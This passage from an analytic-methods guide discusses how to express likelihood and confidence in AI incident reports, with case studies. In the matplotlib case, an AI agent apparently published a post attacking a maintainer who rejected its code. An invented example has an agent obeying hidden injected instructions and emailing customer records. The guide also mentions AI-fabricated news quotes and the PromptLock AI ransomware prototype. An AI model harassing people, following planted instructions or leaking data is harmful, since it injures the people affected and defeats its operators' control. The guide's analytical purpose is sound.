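Shambaugh clearly marks many of his judgments as judgments. In his first post, preserved as AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), he writes that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". He also asks the operator to come forward, because he needs to know which model the agent used and what was in its personality file. But the summary at the top says without such caution that the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the post in an attempt to damage his reputation. He repeats that summary above his later posts, so someone who reads only the opening lines sees autonomy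 and intent presented as established facts.

The fourth post on The Shamblog gives odds for three explanations: a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human wrote the attack post or prompted a chatbot by hand. On those odds, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that an AI system wrote the text, but only a 75 per cent chance that nobody directed it. Using the word "autonomously" combines these two claims and hides the difference in their odds.

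The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that a program was running, since few people could keep up that pace. They are much weaker evidence that nobody gave it instructions, because, as Shambaugh acknowledges, the operator could have sent a message at any point. Shambaugh also treats the agent's comments inconsistently. In his third post, he warns readers not to rely much on a confused comment in which the agent wrote that its operator's guidance came after the incident. In his fourth, he lists the agent's comments making that claim as evidence of autonomy. The operator's statement agrees with them, but it isn't independent support because the operator controls the agent.

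Outside writers differed in how much they assumed. Willison (2026) called the code change "clearly AI generated" and found the crustacean emoji on the account's profile suspicious because OpenClaw users favour such emoji. A human posing as an agent might well choose the same one. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that it was "probably a bit much" to say the agent had cyberbullied anyone.

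Shambaugh's summary could meet the third standard with a few more sentences:

> A post attacking a matplotlib maintainer appeared on an AI agent's blog after he rejected the agent's code. An AI system almost certainly wrote the post. The maintainer judges that the agent probably acted without human direction, assuming that an anonymous statement from its operator is broadly true. If the statement is false, a person may have used AI to harass him. The operator's messages to the agent, or a dated history of the agent's personality file, could change this judgment.

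Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little to potential targets, because both autonomous and directed attacks are now possible. He is right about targets, but the explanation matters more to a regulator deciding whether to focus on operators who misuse agents or on how agents behave when nobody is watching them.

The AI Incident Database's own entry, *Incident 1373* (2026), is more careful in its prose than in its data fields. The title contains "Allegedly", and the description attributes the story to Shambaugh and notes that nobody had identified the operator or the model. That remained true after the operator came forward, because the operator stayed anonymous and described switching between several companies' models. But the description leaves out the operator's account, even though Shambaugh's post about it is one of the six attached reports. The data fields list OpenClaw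 and Moltbook as alleged developers, and MJ Rathbun as one of its own deployers. Under Atherton and McGregor's October guide, all three would belong in the field for implicated systems.

The episode led to a second incident when Ars Technica, a technology news site, published a story about the attack with AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said. Ars retracted the story with a notice that it "did not meet our standards". In his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that he asked Ars to give the specific reason so that people would not think the facts of the wider story were wrong. He says this had "already happened". An editor handling such a retraction has to work out which claims depended on the withdrawn article. The evidence for the attack did not depend on it, although the false quotations did.

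Ars admitted that it had used AI to generate the quotations, but the database's title for the second incident includes the phrase "Purportedly AI-Generated Text". The database's current rules call for editors to state an admitted event plainly. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) is better on this point because it does so. If editors write "purportedly" about undisputed facts, readers will have trouble recognising real doubt when they see the word elsewhere.

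## Stating likelihood and confidence

Words such as "allegedly" and "purportedly" mark a claim as doubtful without showing how doubtful it is. ICD 203 has analysts express likelihood and confidence separately. It sets a fixed scale for likelihood but does not define the confidence levels, which agencies have used to mean different things.

### The seven-band scale

When analysts put a likelihood into words, ODNI requires them to use one of two sets of terms.

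| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets of terms must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share a boundary, so an analyst who thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance can call it "likely" or "very likely". The bands also differ in width, with "likely" covering 25 percentage points and "almost certain" only four.

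Threat reports often use words that are not on the scale, such as "may", "could" and "possible". "Attackers could use this model to write malware" is true whether the chance is 2 per cent or 90 per cent.

### How a judgment can be likely with low confidence

Suppose an accounts clerk sends money to a fraudster after a phone call from someone who sounds exactly like her boss. Nobody recorded the call. The boss has hours of speeches online, so his voice would be easy to clone. The clerk has worked with him for years, so a human impressionist would have had trouble fooling her. An analyst might judge that the caller likely used a cloned voice, with a probability of about 70 per cent. The analyst's confidence would be low, because the judgment depends on one person's memory of a stressful call.

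Now suppose a laboratory has run an AI agent 1,000 times on the same task, and the agent leaked a password in 700 of the runs. The chance of a leak on the next run is also about 70 per cent, but confidence in this estimate is high.

New evidence would change the two estimates by different amounts. Ten more runs without a leak would lower the laboratory's estimate only to 700 in 1,010, or 69 per cent. If police found a fake recording of the boss on a suspect's laptop, the estimate that the voice was cloned would rise to nearly 100 per cent. A reader who sees "likely" with low confidence knows that it may be worth looking for more evidence before doing anything drastic.

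The directive bars analysts from stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. If an analyst wrote "we assess with low confidence that the caller likely used a cloned voice", readers could think "low confidence" made the event less probable than "likely" implies. A separate sentence also leaves room to explain why confidence is low.

### The trouble with confidence levels

Researchers at the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, reviewed the history of confidence levels in a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released under freedom of information law. The two-sentence rule began with complaints from senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance to separate likelihood from confidence, and the rule entered ICD 203 in 2015. Confusion between the two continued, and agencies were still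 issuing their own new guidance in late 2018.

Most agencies agreed on three levels but not on what should decide between them. All of them emphasized source quality most. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. These differences would matter for AI reports. If an agency had complete account logs from a user who may have been posing as a security tester, it might have high confidence in a judgment about the user's purpose if it looked only at the source, but low confidence if it allowed for deception. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default, according to the university's researchers.

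A deeper problem is that likelihood and confidence rest on the same evidence. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary countries. They find it plausible to judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but nonsensical to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade. Their objection is fair when an analyst calls an event almost certain from one anonymous tip. ICD 203 permits pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence, but weak evidence is usually a reason to move the probability away from the ends of the scale.

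The researchers set out four options:

- **Reinforce:** keep confidence levels, define them clearly and have every agency use them in the same way. They suggest testing new guidance first and being prepared for it to fail.
- **Refine:** rebuild the concept, which came from statistics and may not suit judgments that involve no calculation.
- **Replace:** find another way to express uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

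They ask readers for their views on these options rather than choosing between them. But they doubt that better guidance alone would be enough, because they suspect the concept itself is flawed.

Some reports give a confidence level but no likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers naturally took these as statements of how likely the claim was. Anthropic likewise attributed its 2025 espionage case with "high confidence" and gave no likelihood.

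An AI company can avoid much of this trouble by publishing its own definitions, as the Center for Internet Security does, and by giving a reason each time it uses a level. The reason is more useful than the label because it helps readers know what evidence to look for, as in "Low confidence, because nobody recorded the call."

### What people think the words mean

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent, but their report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, the report's main author, later said they expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

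Standard scales are meant to prevent such misunderstandings. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that almost all intelligence organisations adopted standard sets of words after the Iraq failure. Without them, analysts use a much larger vocabulary. In a study for *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018), 26 British analysts saw 11 circles, each with a different share shaded black, and described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. They used 145 different phrases. "Likely" meant anything from 60 to 80 per cent, "unlikely" from 10 to 40 and "possible" from 10 to 60. Nobody used "roughly even chance", the official US term for the middle of the scale.

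Readers have similar trouble. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how people interpret the probability words used by the panel, the UN body that assesses climate science. In the study, 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and judged what probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and another could also open a table of definitions. Two more groups saw a percentage range beside each word, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

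When the sentences did not include percentages, 53 per cent of best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, compared with 41 per cent when they did. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90 per cent, but a quarter of the participants took it to mean less than 70 per cent. The median reading of "very unlikely", defined as less than 10 per cent, was 33 per cent without the percentages and 17 per cent with them. Some of that error may come from the test, because Budescu and colleagues had reworded several sentences as double negatives, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

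A later study by Budescu and others covered 24 countries. Most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, Fordham Now reported, and adding numbers doubled the share who read the most extreme terms correctly. Even with the numbers shown, only 40 per cent of answers matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that participants' views about the climate may have affected their answers. People who read about AI risks also have strong views, which may affect how they interpret likelihood terms.

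Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the ICD 203 scale. They showed 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports. For each statement, participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the analysts had in mind. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 per cent, so a participant who answered 1 to 15 per cent shared 10 points out of 19 and scored 53 per cent.

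The average overlap was 32 per cent for people who saw only the words and 66 per cent for those who saw the range in brackets. Neither a link to a table nor a pop-up box helped much. In an earlier online survey by Budescu, people opened the table only about one time in eight. A table of definitions at the back of a threat report is therefore unlikely to be much use.

The overlap measure penalises precise answers. A participant who answers 10 to 15 per cent for "very unlikely" is within the official range but scores only 33 per cent. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people that used NATO's scale and three measures, one of which lacks this flaw. Numbers did better than words on all three. Adding words to the numbers did not improve results further, so the words may mainly serve to make writers comfortable.

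### Calibration and the Brier score

Numbers also let people check how good an analyst's judgments are. **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated company makes 100 forecasts at 80 per cent, about 80 of the events should happen.

The **Brier score** measures the error in a single forecast as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 0.8 probability that criminals will advertise a hacked version of its model by June. If they do, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they don't, it is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

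Overstating or understating a probability worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.8 can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Saying 1.0 to sound decisive would raise the expected score to 0.20, and saying 0.5 to play safe would raise it to 0.25.

One score proves little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Even ten forecasts are too few to judge an analyst by. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes ten independent forecasts at 80 per cent has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing six or fewer come true.

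Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used a much larger sample, drawn from reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached a probability to most of their forecasts in the internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Outside experts then determined whether the forecast events had happened.

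For 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, the average Brier score was 0.074. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had been on the right side of 50 per cent. The average score can be broken into three parts:

**average score = variance − discrimination + calibration error**

**0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016**

A forecaster who knew how often such events happen overall, and gave that same figure for every forecast, would score 0.240, the variance. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. Most of the Canadian analysts' success came from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

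Most of the error came from underconfidence. The analysts could tell which events would happen better than their cautious probabilities suggested, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75 per cent to 90 and 25 per cent to 10. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. If an AI company tends to overstate threats, the same correction would make its errors worse.

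The study covers one division of one agency, and the analysts had some freedom to choose what to forecast. Leaving out the unclear cases made little difference. The average rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave ambiguous outcomes partial scores, and to 0.097 when they counted vague words such as "could" and "might" as 50 per cent. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), converted the words in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. An organisation that uses its words consistently can therefore score its forecasts without publishing percentages.

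### Whether finer probabilities carry information

An analyst who thinks an event has a 78 per cent chance but writes "likely" discards some detail. Friedman and colleagues tested whether such detail is worth keeping. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, in which 1,832 volunteers competed to predict world events between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions with percentages, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

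Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, as if the volunteer could give only a word. On the ICD 203 scale, for example, 78 per cent becomes 67.5 per cent. They then calculated how much the rounding worsened the Brier scores.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all volunteers | Average increase in error, top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
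| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" or its absence | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The largest percentages look dramatic partly because the best forecasters had so little error to begin with. Someone who gives an event a 2 per cent chance scores 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. With only two bands, that forecast becomes 25 per cent and scores 0.0625.

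Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should express likelihood in numbers as well as words. Their results are strong evidence against relying on "we assess" or a confidence level alone, but much weaker evidence against ICD 203's seven bands, because rounding to those bands reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The results also count against Dhami's suggestion that all bands should be the same width. Equal bands reduced accuracy more on average, because the difference between 2 and 10 per cent matters more than that between 42 and 50.

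The volunteers forecast events that would be settled in 76 days on average, so the results may not apply to long-range predictions about AI. The volunteers also did not judge past events, which attribution requires. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to help at least as much with judgments about past events, but they have no data to show it.

### Analysts' objections to numbers

Dhami summarises the reasons Canadian analysts gave Barnes for disliking numerical probabilities. The analysts found it hard to calculate a number for a one-off event, worried that numbers would look more precise than they were, and feared that managers would use them to grade performance.

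The first complaint applies equally to words. An analyst who chooses "likely" over "very likely" has already decided that the probability is below about 80 per cent. Estimating a probability doesn't require a formula, and the tournament volunteers mostly managed with informal judgment.

False precision is a more serious worry. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Giving a range instead of a single number solves most of this problem. Budescu (2016) proposed that climate scientists print the standard range beside each term and narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates.

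Readers have good reason to want forecasts graded. Analysts understandably fear grading, but the Canadian results suggest they may have less to fear than they think. The Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers, yet they made few between 40 and 60 per cent, even though analysts who know they will be graded could keep their forecasts close to 50 per cent.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that stating probabilities as numbers rather than words helped forecasters' credibility when they had called an event improbable and it then happened. Numbers hurt their credibility when the improbable event did not happen, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts. The paper also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, which is a disadvantage for an analyst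 who is supposed to inform a decision without steering it.

Some writers may prefer words to numbers because they want to influence readers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments in which people with an incentive to persuade used language strategically. Someone who knows the chance is 57 per cent can write "it is probable" and hope readers imagine something higher. A security company that writes "likely" without a range has the same opportunity, whether or not it intends to use it.

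### Which AI claims anyone can score

Only some judgments receive a Brier score. Of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports, about 60 per cent were plain forecasts, 15 per cent were conditional forecasts and 25 per cent were explanations of past or current events. After Mandel and Barnes removed the forecasts without numbers, those with unclear outcomes and a few others, they could score 39 per cent of the total. AI incident and threat reports consist mostly of explanations, so the share of their judgments that could be scored would probably be lower.

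| Claim | Whether anyone can score it |
|---|---|
| "Criminals will advertise a hacked version of this model by 30 June" | Yes, if the forecaster defines what counts |
| "If the developer publishes the model, fraud will rise" | Only if the developer publishes it and people agree on a measure of fraud |
| "This group probably ran the campaign" | Only if strong evidence, such as the group's own records, later settles the question |
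| "The model was trying to deceive its testers" | Not directly, but a forecast of how often it will repeat the behaviour can be tested |
| "The attack would have failed without AI" | No, because nobody can observe the alternative |
| "AI-enabled attacks will become more sophisticated" | Not until someone defines "sophisticated" and sets a date |

Shambaugh's 75 per cent estimate that the matplotlib agent acted without its operator's direction or approval could one day be scored. If the operator's messages came to light, his Brier score would be about 0.06 if he was right and 0.56 if he was wrong. But the attributions that are later settled may be unusual, such as those where police caught the attacker, so a company's good record on them would not prove that it is equally good at the rest.

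Asking readers what probabilities a vague report implied is a poor way to score its accuracy afterwards. Researchers have tried this with US intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that work, points out that the probabilities readers inferred were strongly correlated with their own forecasts. The scores may therefore reflect the accuracy of the readers' forecasts rather than that of the reports.

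A company whose reports mainly explain past events could still build a track record by adding a few dated forecasts to each report. Anyone could check the forecasts a year later without seeing the company's logs.

### British and climate-science alternatives

British intelligence analysts state likelihood using the probability yardstick, a scale from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own terms for likelihood.

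| UK yardstick | Probability | Climate panel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | Over 66% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | Over 90% |
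| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | Over 99% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its bands, so an analyst who estimates a 77 per cent chance must round up or down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the scale in January 2024, when it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

"Realistic possibility" is the least suitable term on the yardstick. A reader could easily take it to mean anything that is not absurd. It meant 25 to 50 per cent on an older British defence scale. None of Dhami's 26 analysts used it, and Barnes banned it from his Canadian unit because it combines two expressions of probability.

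The climate panel's bands overlap, since anything over 90 per cent is also over 66 per cent. A reader may not realise that "likely" formally includes near-certainty. The scales also conflict. An event with an 85 per cent chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" to the climate panel. An AI report with an international audience should therefore print the percentages.

The panel's more useful idea is to rate evidence and agreement separately before choosing a confidence level. It rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence runs from very low to very high and increases with both.

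Rating evidence and agreement separately would suit AI incidents well. When forty news stories repeat one developer's statement, an analyst could write "limited evidence, high agreement", and readers would see that the agreement is worth little. When a developer's logs and a victim's forensic report are both detailed but conflict, the analyst could write "robust evidence, low agreement". Labeling both cases "low confidence" would hide the fact that the analyst needs another source in the first case and an explanation of the conflict in the second.

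### A template for an AI incident

Budescu and colleagues recommend defining an event precisely before giving its probability, because readers may otherwise disagree about the event as well as the odds. "An AI-enabled attack is likely" has this problem, since "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent ran the whole operation or that someone used a chatbot to correct the spelling. They also recommend naming the source of the uncertainty. Combined with ICD 203's rules, this gives a template of three sentences:

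> It is [likelihood term] ([range]) that [a specific actor or system did a specific thing]. Confidence in this judgment is [low, moderate or high] because [the main strength and the main weakness of the evidence]. [A specific piece of evidence] would [raise or lower] the likelihood.

For the invented case of Orrin Freight, whose AI agent emailed customer records to a stranger, the result might be:

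> It is very likely (80–95%) that hidden instructions in an incoming message caused Orrin's agent to email the customer records. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because, although analysts read the developer's complete logs for that day, no independent source shows what the agent did inside Orrin's software. Software records showing that an employee had scheduled the email before the message arrived would sharply lower the likelihood.

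## Testing rival explanations

Under ICD 203's fourth tradecraft standard, analysis of alternatives, ODNI expects analysts to identify plausible alternative explanations and assess them, for instance by discussing what each one assumes and how likely it is. Otherwise, readers told that an explanation has an 80 per cent chance of being right may never hear about the explanations that make up the other 20 per cent. Analysts should also name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. The standard matters most when a judgment is very uncertain or complex, or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

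The key assumptions check, which appears in CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, is one of the simplest techniques for meeting the standard. As *Key Assumptions Check* summarizes it, analysts write their current conclusion where everyone can see it, list every stated or unstated premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenge each one. They then keep the premises that the conclusion depends on and identify what information would undermine them. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is more elaborate and compares several explanations in a matrix.

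### What ESET knew about PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU), so we can check which conclusions analysts would have reached by applying each technique to the early evidence.

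ESET's Anton Cherepanov found the code on 25 August on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, all he knew about its origin was that someone had uploaded it in the United States. But he had good evidence that it used AI. He told ESET in an interview that the code contained fixed prompts and the name of an OpenAI model.

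The evidence of a crime was much weaker. CyberScoop reported that ESET had seen no sign of attacks in the data its products send back, and that a function for destroying data looked unfinished. The Bitcoin address for ransom payments appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous creator of Bitcoin, so a criminal who used it would not receive the money.

In its 27 August press release, ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept but also "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate". NYU announced its research the next day, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights*. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which an AI model plans and carries out a ransomware attack. The researchers contacted ESET, which on 3 September added to its original post that their prototype "closely resembles" the PromptLock samples. Md Raz, the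 paper's lead author, confirmed in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'* that the team had uploaded the code to VirusTotal during final testing.

Accounts of the correction conflict. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's engineering school, reports that ESET learned the code was NYU's two days after announcing its discovery. ESET's note came a week after the press release, although the company may have known earlier. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, which followed a call from the researchers, states that ESET believed the code was functional ransomware made by malicious actors. This contradicts ESET's statements from August, which already called the code a proof of concept or a work in progress.

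But those words left open whether the author was a researcher or a criminal, and the press release suggested a criminal. CyberScoop's first story opened with ESET's claim to have found AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", meaning in real use. A key assumptions check might have exposed the unstated premise that new malware on VirusTotal comes from criminals or their victims. Researchers also upload files there, and the NYU team had not clearly marked its own as academic work.

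### Building an ACH matrix

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, developed ACH because analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence to support it. They can find plenty without noticing that most of it would fit other explanations equally well. Heuer let analysts use whatever notation they liked in the matrix. The version that Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* uses numbers:

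1. List hypotheses that exclude one another and, preferably, cover every possibility.
2. List the relevant evidence, including anything that should be present but is missing.
3. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate it against every hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis.
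5. Drop evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and recalculate the totals.
6. Rank the hypotheses. The one with the total closest to zero is the most likely.

For PromptLock, the hypotheses could be that criminals were using the code, that researchers wrote it to study the threat, or that someone else wrote it as a hoax or to test security products. The third hypothesis is limited to "someone else" because the NYU team was itself running tests, so the true explanation would otherwise fit both the second and third hypotheses.

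The ratings below are illustrative, and use only what ESET could have known on 27 August.

| Evidence | Criminal tool in use | Research prototype | Hoax or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code contains prompts for an AI model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal from the US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ESET found no victims | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| The destructive function is unfinished | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The payment address appears to be Nakamoto's | −2 | 1 | 2 |
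| Versions exist for both Windows and Linux | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing clearly identifies the code as research | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−4** | **−1** | **−1** |

The first two rows drop out because their evidence fits every hypothesis equally well. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. Dropping these rows does not change the totals, but it shows readers how few pieces of evidence the ranking depends on.

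The matrix ranks criminal use as the least likely explanation but does not settle which of the other two is right. That seems a fair result given what people outside NYU knew on 27 August. Once the researchers came forward, an analyst could have added a row for their matching prototype, with ratings of −2, 2 and −2. The totals would then be −6, −1 and −3, giving the research prototype the highest score.

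In Heuer's full procedure, analysts also test how much the ranking depends on a few items of evidence, report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and list future events that would change the assessment. Without the Bitcoin address, the early total for criminal use would be −2, only one point behind the others. Checking who owned the address would therefore have been worth ESET's time.

The lack of victims scores only −1 because ESET's data covers machines that run its products, and a new criminal tool might not have reached any of them. Heuer distinguishes between a hypothesis with no evidence for it and one with evidence against it. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. India had good reason to hide its preparations, so the lack of visible signs proved little. Heuer advises analysts who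 are about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any.

### Problems with the arithmetic

Mandel and colleagues show how adding up only the negative ratings can produce a perverse ranking.

| | Ratings for five pieces of evidence | Total of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

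Four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A, while B has almost no support. ACH still ranks B as more likely because supporting evidence doesn't affect its rankings. This gives vague hypotheses an advantage. "Somebody was experimenting with something" would rank high in the PromptLock matrix because hardly any evidence could contradict it.

Heuer concentrates on contradictions because supporting evidence may fit several hypotheses, whereas one solid contradiction can be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this reasoning misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. A single black swan disproves "all swans are white" because that claim covers every swan, but a single clue would rarely disprove a claim about one case, such as "criminals are using PromptLock." Even Nakamoto's address might be a placeholder that a careless criminal forgot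 to replace.

ACH also does not prompt analysts to consider base rates, meaning how often each kind of explanation turns out to be true in similar cases, and its matrix has no obvious place for them. For example, if criminals had written 95 of the last 100 new ransomware files on VirusTotal, an analyst should need strong evidence before deciding that the next one was a hoax.

Mandel and colleagues also object that nobody has clearly defined "consistent". It could mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. The two probabilities can be very different. Almost every ransomware attack involves a demand for money, but most demands for money don't involve ransomware.

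Heuer calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. That defence is reasonable, but it means the totals deserve little weight in a published report. The matrix is more useful as a record of the reasoning, because a colleague who disagrees can point to a particular rating. However, ACH did not make analysts more accurate in Mandel and colleagues' own experiment.

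### The same case with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule takes account of both support and base rates. An analyst starts with a probability for each hypothesis before considering the new evidence, called the **prior**. The analyst multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

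**P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)**

P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) across all the hypotheses. Here is the calculation for ESET's failure to find any victims, again with illustrative numbers.

| | Criminal tool in use | Research prototype | Hoax or test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of finding no victims | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Prior × chance | 0.150 | 0.285 | 0.190 | 0.625 |
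| New probability | 24% | 46% | 30% | 100% |

The probability of criminal use falls from 50 per cent to 24 per cent. A research prototype remains one and a half times as likely as a hoax or test, because a lack of victims is equally probable under both explanations.

The analyst can then use these results as the priors for the next piece of evidence. Suppose Nakamoto's address had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a criminal tool in use and a 20 per cent chance of appearing under either of the other hypotheses. The probabilities would become about 3, 58 and 39 per cent. This calculation assumes that, under each hypothesis, the lack of victims does not make the address more or less likely to appear. If both clues arose because the tool was unfinished, the analyst would be counting much the same fact twice.

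### How far to trust the numbers

The priors should come from base rates where possible. ESET could have counted how many of the new ransomware samples in its records came from criminals, researchers and hoaxers. But it knew of no earlier AI-powered ransomware, so it would have had to choose a comparison group. Using all new ransomware, for example, could easily give different priors from using only samples with no known victims.

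Base rates also change. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts have since observed attackers using AI-powered malware, so someone who found a similar file now should probably set a higher prior for criminal use than they would have in August 2025.

The 0.3 could come from past cases too. ESET could check how often its products recorded no infections in the first few days of ransomware campaigns that later proved real. The 0.95 leaves a small chance that a prototype or hoax would turn up on a customer's machine.

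When such records don't exist, the numbers are guesses, and an analyst should try other values. If the chance of finding no victims of a real criminal tool were 0.6 instead of 0.3, criminal use would be the most likely explanation at 39 per cent, followed by the research prototype at 37 per cent.

Leaving out a hypothesis can matter even more. ESET had suggested that PromptLock might be a work in progress, but an unfinished criminal tool fits none of the three columns. Suppose the analyst divides the 50 per cent prior for criminal use equally between a tool in use and an unfinished one, and gives the unfinished tool a 0.95 chance of having no victims. The probabilities become 10 per cent for a criminal tool in use, 30 for an unfinished one, 36 for a research prototype and 24 for a hoax or test. The chance that a criminal wrote the code is now 40 per cent instead of 24, on the same evidence.

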